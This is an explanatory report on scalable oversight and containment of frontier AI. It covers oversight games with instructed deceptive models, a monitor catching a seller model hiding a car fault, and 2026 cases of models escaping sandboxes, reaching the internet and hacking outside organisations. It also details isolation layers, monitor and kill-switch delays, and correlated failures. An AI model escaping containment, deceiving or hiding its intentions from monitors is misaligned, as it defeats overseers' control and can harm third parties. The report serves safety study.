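|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | 5.8% | 3.2% | 1.7% |
| 200 | 24.0% | 25.0% | 21.0% | 16.8% |
| 400 | 50.0% | 57.7% | 55.7% | 52.0% |
| 800 | 90.9% | 94.0% | 93.8% | 93.2% |

So extra steps help only if the Guard already has more than a small advantage. With a 100-point advantage, one step would succeed 15% of the time and two steps only 13%.

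Chains can help far more when both the gap and the Guard's advantage are large. If the gap is 1,500 points and the advantage is 1,200, a single step succeeds 15% of the time, while a chain of nine succeeds 98% of the time. But an advantage of 1,200 points means the Guard would beat an equally able Houdini 999 times in 1,000, and the success rates in the four games suggest that none of them gives the Guard an advantage close to that.

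When the Guard is very likely to win each step, the chain's chance of failure is roughly the number of steps times the chance of failure at each step, or n × 10^((D/n − a)/400). Adding steps increases the first factor and reduces the second. The product is smallest when n is about D × ln(10)/400, which is one step for every 174 points of the gap. Rounded to whole steps, the best number is two for a gap of 400 points and nine for 1,500.

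In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rose with the gap. In Backdoor Code, two steps were best for mid-sized gaps, but one step was best for larger gaps because the Houdinis' steeper line had overtaken the Guards'. Engels and colleagues estimate that even with the best chain, the Guard's chance of success falls to almost zero once the gap reaches about 1,000 points.

For Debate, that estimate can't be right, because a judge can always toss a coin and be right about half the time. The calculation doesn't account for this because it extends the fitted lines indefinitely, as if neither side's rating ever levels off.

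### How much the estimates can bear

The strongest and weakest of the 14 models were 274 points apart, so all four success rates at a gap of 400 points depend on straight lines continuing beyond the data. In the games the models played, even the strongest Houdinis won little more than half of their Backdoor Code games against the weakest Guards, so the 10.0% estimate for Guards depends heavily on extrapolation. The 14 models are also far weaker than the best models of 2026, and the same lines may not apply to those.

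Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general ability, as the weaker models' results in the counting game suggest.

The Houdinis were deceptive only because they were instructed to be. Training them to deceive would have been more realistic, but many of the models belonged to companies, and outsiders couldn't train them. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that relying on instructions may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. They are also cautious about the high escape rates in Wargames, since describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out.

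The researchers tested single steps of oversight and multiplied the success rates. As with repeated attempts on a barrier, this is correct only if the steps are independent. If two steps that each succeed 76% of the time always succeeded or failed together, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 58%. If Houdinis learned from earlier defeats, the chain would succeed less than 58% of the time.

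A more basic problem is that defeating a model doesn't make it trustworthy. A Guard that finds a flaw in a program can keep people from using it, but the model that wrote the program is just as likely to write another flawed one. Nested oversight would then use that same model to oversee the next one. To trust the model, developers would have to change its behaviour and confirm that the change was real, and none of the four games includes this step.

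Engels and colleagues leave open whether scalable oversight will work in the real world, and think the most important next step is to measure more realistic games. They hope such measurements could eventually let researchers estimate the chance that people lose control of a superintelligence. They call this chance the Compton constant, after a story that the physicist Arthur Compton and his colleagues estimated the risk of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test.

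### Warnings that the weaker side can't use

*Minimal Oversight* (2026) objects that these measurements lack a theory of how to allocate oversight. A company that knows how often a Guard fails at each gap still doesn't know which of its AI agents to check most closely. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) treats the work as background to a different approach, which aims to give formal guarantees about a system while people are using it.

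In the Debate and Backdoor Code games, the Guard wins as soon as it reaches the right verdict, but in practice somebody also has to act on the verdict. *Thinking Out Loud* (Coffey, Odoi and colleagues, 2026) examined this difficulty.

The researchers had one AI model try to sell a used car to another for $12,600. Such a car was usually worth $10,990 to $12,540, but this one's transmission was failing and might need replacing within months, at a cost of about $6,000. Only the seller had this information, and the researchers instructed it not to tell the buyer. In some trials, a small third model read the seller's private reasoning and messages, and warned the buyer whenever it detected concealment.

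The warnings made buyers walk away more often. But the less capable buyers often couldn't turn a warning into a fair counter-offer, and still accepted bad deals. Subtracting the repair cost from the usual value gives a fair price of only about $5,000 to $6,500. In a separate test, the researchers told the seller that a monitor might be reading its reasoning. The seller changed its behaviour but didn't completely stop concealing the fault.

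This monitor had a much easier job than most overseers because it could compare the seller's private writing with what the seller told the buyer. Coffey and colleagues checked 60 of its warnings by hand, which can reveal false alarms but not concealment that the monitor missed. Even after a correct warning, the buyer still had to negotiate, which it was bad at. Cancelling the sale after any warning would have protected both the weakest and the strongest buyers whenever the monitor caught the concealment, but it would also have ruled out a sale at $5,500 that a better negotiator might have been glad to get.

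## 2026: containing frontier models in practice

In the Wargames experiment, a model escaped by describing its escape to another model. In 2026, models also escaped from real computing environments that their developers had built to contain them.

### Breaches in July and September

In July, OpenAI's models got past the controls that isolated them during a test of their hacking ability and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI wrote in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and that it had reduced their safeguards to measure their full ability. The isolation therefore had less support than usual from other protections.

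OpenAI announced new precautions in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* on 18 August because of the break-in and early evidence about Astra, an upcoming model. OpenAI later concluded that Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, it was the first model the company had rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. The barriers around a model in training are mostly software, so a model with this skill is unusually well equipped to get through them.

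OpenAI also stopped some training of its newest models for two weeks and paused its largest training run, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

On 20 September, a research model in training gained limited internet access and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026).

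A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), states that monitors detected the September breach within 15 minutes and a person began checking the alert three minutes later, but it took about two and a half hours to stop the job. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch failed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes rules that gave staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert was a false alarm and otherwise required them to pause the job immediately. If staff had met this deadline in September, the job would have stopped within an hour.

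Like OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed cases in which models under evaluation accessed real organisations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Anthropic said that Claude had hacked three companies, according to a headline in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. But in August Anthropic argued that its guardrails prevent the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's, as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

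### What each layer does

On 18 November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from training to public release. OpenAI calls its approach defence in depth. The company uses several kinds of protection so that if one fails, another can prevent the harm, reduce it or alert someone who can intervene.

| Layer | What it does | How it helps if another layer fails |
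|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Trains the model to behave as its developers intend | A well-aligned model doesn't exploit a gap in the barriers |
| Isolation | Limits the files, tools and networks the model can reach | Blocks many harmful actions by a badly aligned model |
| Blocking safeguards | Judge requests and actions, and stop dangerous ones | Can stop a dangerous action that the isolation permits |
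| Monitoring and response | Detects abnormal behaviour and intervenes | Can cut an escape short |

During research, isolation consists of three nested barriers. The model works in a sandbox inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that separates the model's work from the machine underneath. A network barrier separates the whole group of computers from the internet. A model that gets out of the sandbox still has to get out of the virtual machine, and even then it can't reach the internet unless the network barrier also fails.

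*OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported the ban on internet access in October. But the model that got out in September was already meant to be offline. A rule against internet access helps only if the barriers enforce it, so the more important changes are to the barriers. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI added blocks at two separate layers after the September breach. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to get out or reach the internet, so it can fix the weaknesses they find.

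If a model gets through anyway, the monitoring system alerts security staff and stops the job automatically. Staff no longer have to decide whether to stop it, which should remove much of September's delay.

For other emergencies, OpenAI built a central halt, described in *Control Room*, that stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The halt acts on the system that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. The output also stops if Control Room itself breaks down.

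The 35 seconds start at the decision. If monitors again took 15 minutes to notice a breach, the model would still have more than 15 minutes to act, and stopping it wouldn't undo anything it had already done on someone else's computers.

Monitoring a model through its written reasoning is also difficult. A model is easier to catch if it writes down its intention to cheat, but Fortune notes that researchers, including some at Anthropic, have found that written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in this reasoning.

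### From research to release

Isolation matters most during research. OpenAI says it can't yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm at that stage, because models in training haven't completed their safety training or reviews. Researchers also run models at too large a scale for people to check every action. For example, OpenAI used 10,000 agents together on the Navier–Stokes problem.

When a model passes a safety review, OpenAI's employees can use it outside the research environment, with access to the internet and the company's internal messages, source code and other internal systems. OpenAI then relies mostly on alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring instead of isolation. It describes this as a large change in risk. Lampson faced the same trade-off in 1973, since a totally isolated program can do little useful work.

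Before staff can use a model, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get around security restrictions and how easily monitors can detect bad behaviour. It also replays records of its employees' programming work to see what the model would do in ordinary use. Lehane (2026) says in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before wider use inside the company. OpenAI reviews the model again before public release. By then it can examine alerts from staff use, and outside groups test its most capable models.

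Under these reviews, a model stays inside the strongest barriers until there is enough evidence to rely on other protections. OpenAI says it has held back models that needed more time, including GPT-6.1 Astra. But if a model behaves well only because it can tell it is being tested, reviewers may release it from isolation even though isolation is the protection most needed.

OpenAI also wants developers to write a safety case before continuing any major reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. Industries where failures can kill people already use them. For a model in training, the argument might be that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors will detect it if it does, and that staff can stop it before it causes serious harm. A reviewer can then ask for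 evidence for each claim.

IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI on the assumptions in its safety case before the September breach. OpenAI had assumed that the model couldn't access the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was wrong, but the second held in this case. Writing the assumptions down made it easier to identify what had to change, though it didn't prevent the breach.

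Eight days after the breach, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still working towards full safety cases. It said matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power would be hard because complex new behaviour emerges at each new level of AI capability. A reviewer may therefore learn little about a model from evidence about its predecessor.

### When layers fail together

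If two layers each fail 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both fail at once 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001). If they always fail for the same reason, both fail 1 time in 100, so the second layer adds no protection.

If even some failures share a cause, most of the benefit is lost. Suppose each layer still fails 1% of the time, but one time in 1,000 a single fault defeats every layer at once, and the remaining failures are independent.

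| Number of layers | All failures independent | A tenth of failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 925 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |

In the middle column, the third layer hardly helps, because nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared fault. Engineers would do better to look for that fault than to add a fourth layer.

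A capable model can be the shared cause of both layers failing. Suppose nine models in ten have no chance of getting past either of two layers, while the most capable one in ten has a 10% chance of getting past each, independently. Averaged over all the models, each layer fails 1% of the time, but both fail together once in 1,000 times, not the once in 10,000 that multiplying the two averages would give. Against the most capable models, both fail once in 100 times. Building the two layers from separate software doesn't remove this problem, since a model good at finding flaws may find one in each.

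In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) ask how much this problem affects methods of training AI to be safe. They imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together once in ten billion times. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

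They then compare seven real techniques with seven conditions that might make them fail, including sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned, and models that collude with each other. Training on human ratings is vulnerable to five of the seven conditions. Weak-to-strong generalization and training on AI ratings are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion. A developer who combined all three would therefore get much less protection than one might expect from three techniques.

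Some other combinations look better, such as debate with representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity to change its behaviour. Dung and Mai think debate could expose a model that pretends to be aligned, but might fail if the debaters collude. Representation engineering has roughly the opposite strengths. Both might still fail if a model learns to behave well only in situations like those in its training, a weakness they find in all but one of the techniques.

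Dung and Mai based these judgements on reasoning rather than experiments, and call their analysis exploratory. Two techniques with the same weakness also won't necessarily fail at the same time. The comparison covers only alignment techniques, not sandboxes or monitors. Isolation is probably less likely than a second training method to fail along with alignment training, because a network barrier doesn't depend on what the model has learned. An AI monitor is less independent if it is a copy of the model it watches, for the same reasons that two copies of a model in a debate are less independent of each other.

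Google DeepMind also uses several layers of defence. Dung and Mai note that the company explicitly cites defence in depth when discussing misuse by people. In 2025, its researchers proposed two lines of defence against misaligned models. The first is to train the model to be aligned, and the second is to use monitoring and access controls to limit the harm if that training fails.

Commercial pressure could weaken several layers at once. The Next Web reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and that Anthropic says it doesn't need to slow down. OpenAI argues that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A company falling behind has a reason to shorten its tests, monitor less and approve models sooner, and separating the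 software layers would not prevent this. OpenAI has proposed that all developers show they have adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed levels of capability, but it hasn't specified the first level or what a developer would have to do to meet the requirement.

### What outsiders can check

These incidents show that particular barriers failed, but neither they nor the theorem that no program can predict harm in every case proves that every barrier must fail. OpenAI says it found and closed the gap behind the September breach, though it doesn't claim its barriers are unbreakable. It says the Hugging Face incident showed that isolated computing environments can't contain highly capable models by themselves.

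The incidents also can't be turned into a failure rate without the number of test runs. EconoTimes reports that California has sued OpenAI over at least 80 incidents in which its agents escaped testing environments. Eighty escapes would be a failure rate of 1% in 8,000 test runs, but 0.001% in eight million. Neither rate would include undetected escapes.

Apparently, no one has yet published a measure of how the new barriers perform against stronger models. OpenAI's own models are useful for testing them, but many attempts would have to fail before the results meant much. If 300 independent attempts all failed, the true chance of an escape could still be as high as 1% per attempt, at 95% confidence. That figure would apply only to the models tested, not to more capable successors, and a model might leave a weakness unreported so that it could use it to escape later.

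Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, acknowledges that the leading AI companies largely set their own rules for managing these risks. In November, the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce began assessing OpenAI's alignment, safeguards and monitoring, as OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said outside researchers would get "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, which could leave the assessors relying on OpenAI's own account of some of the safeguards they are meant to check.
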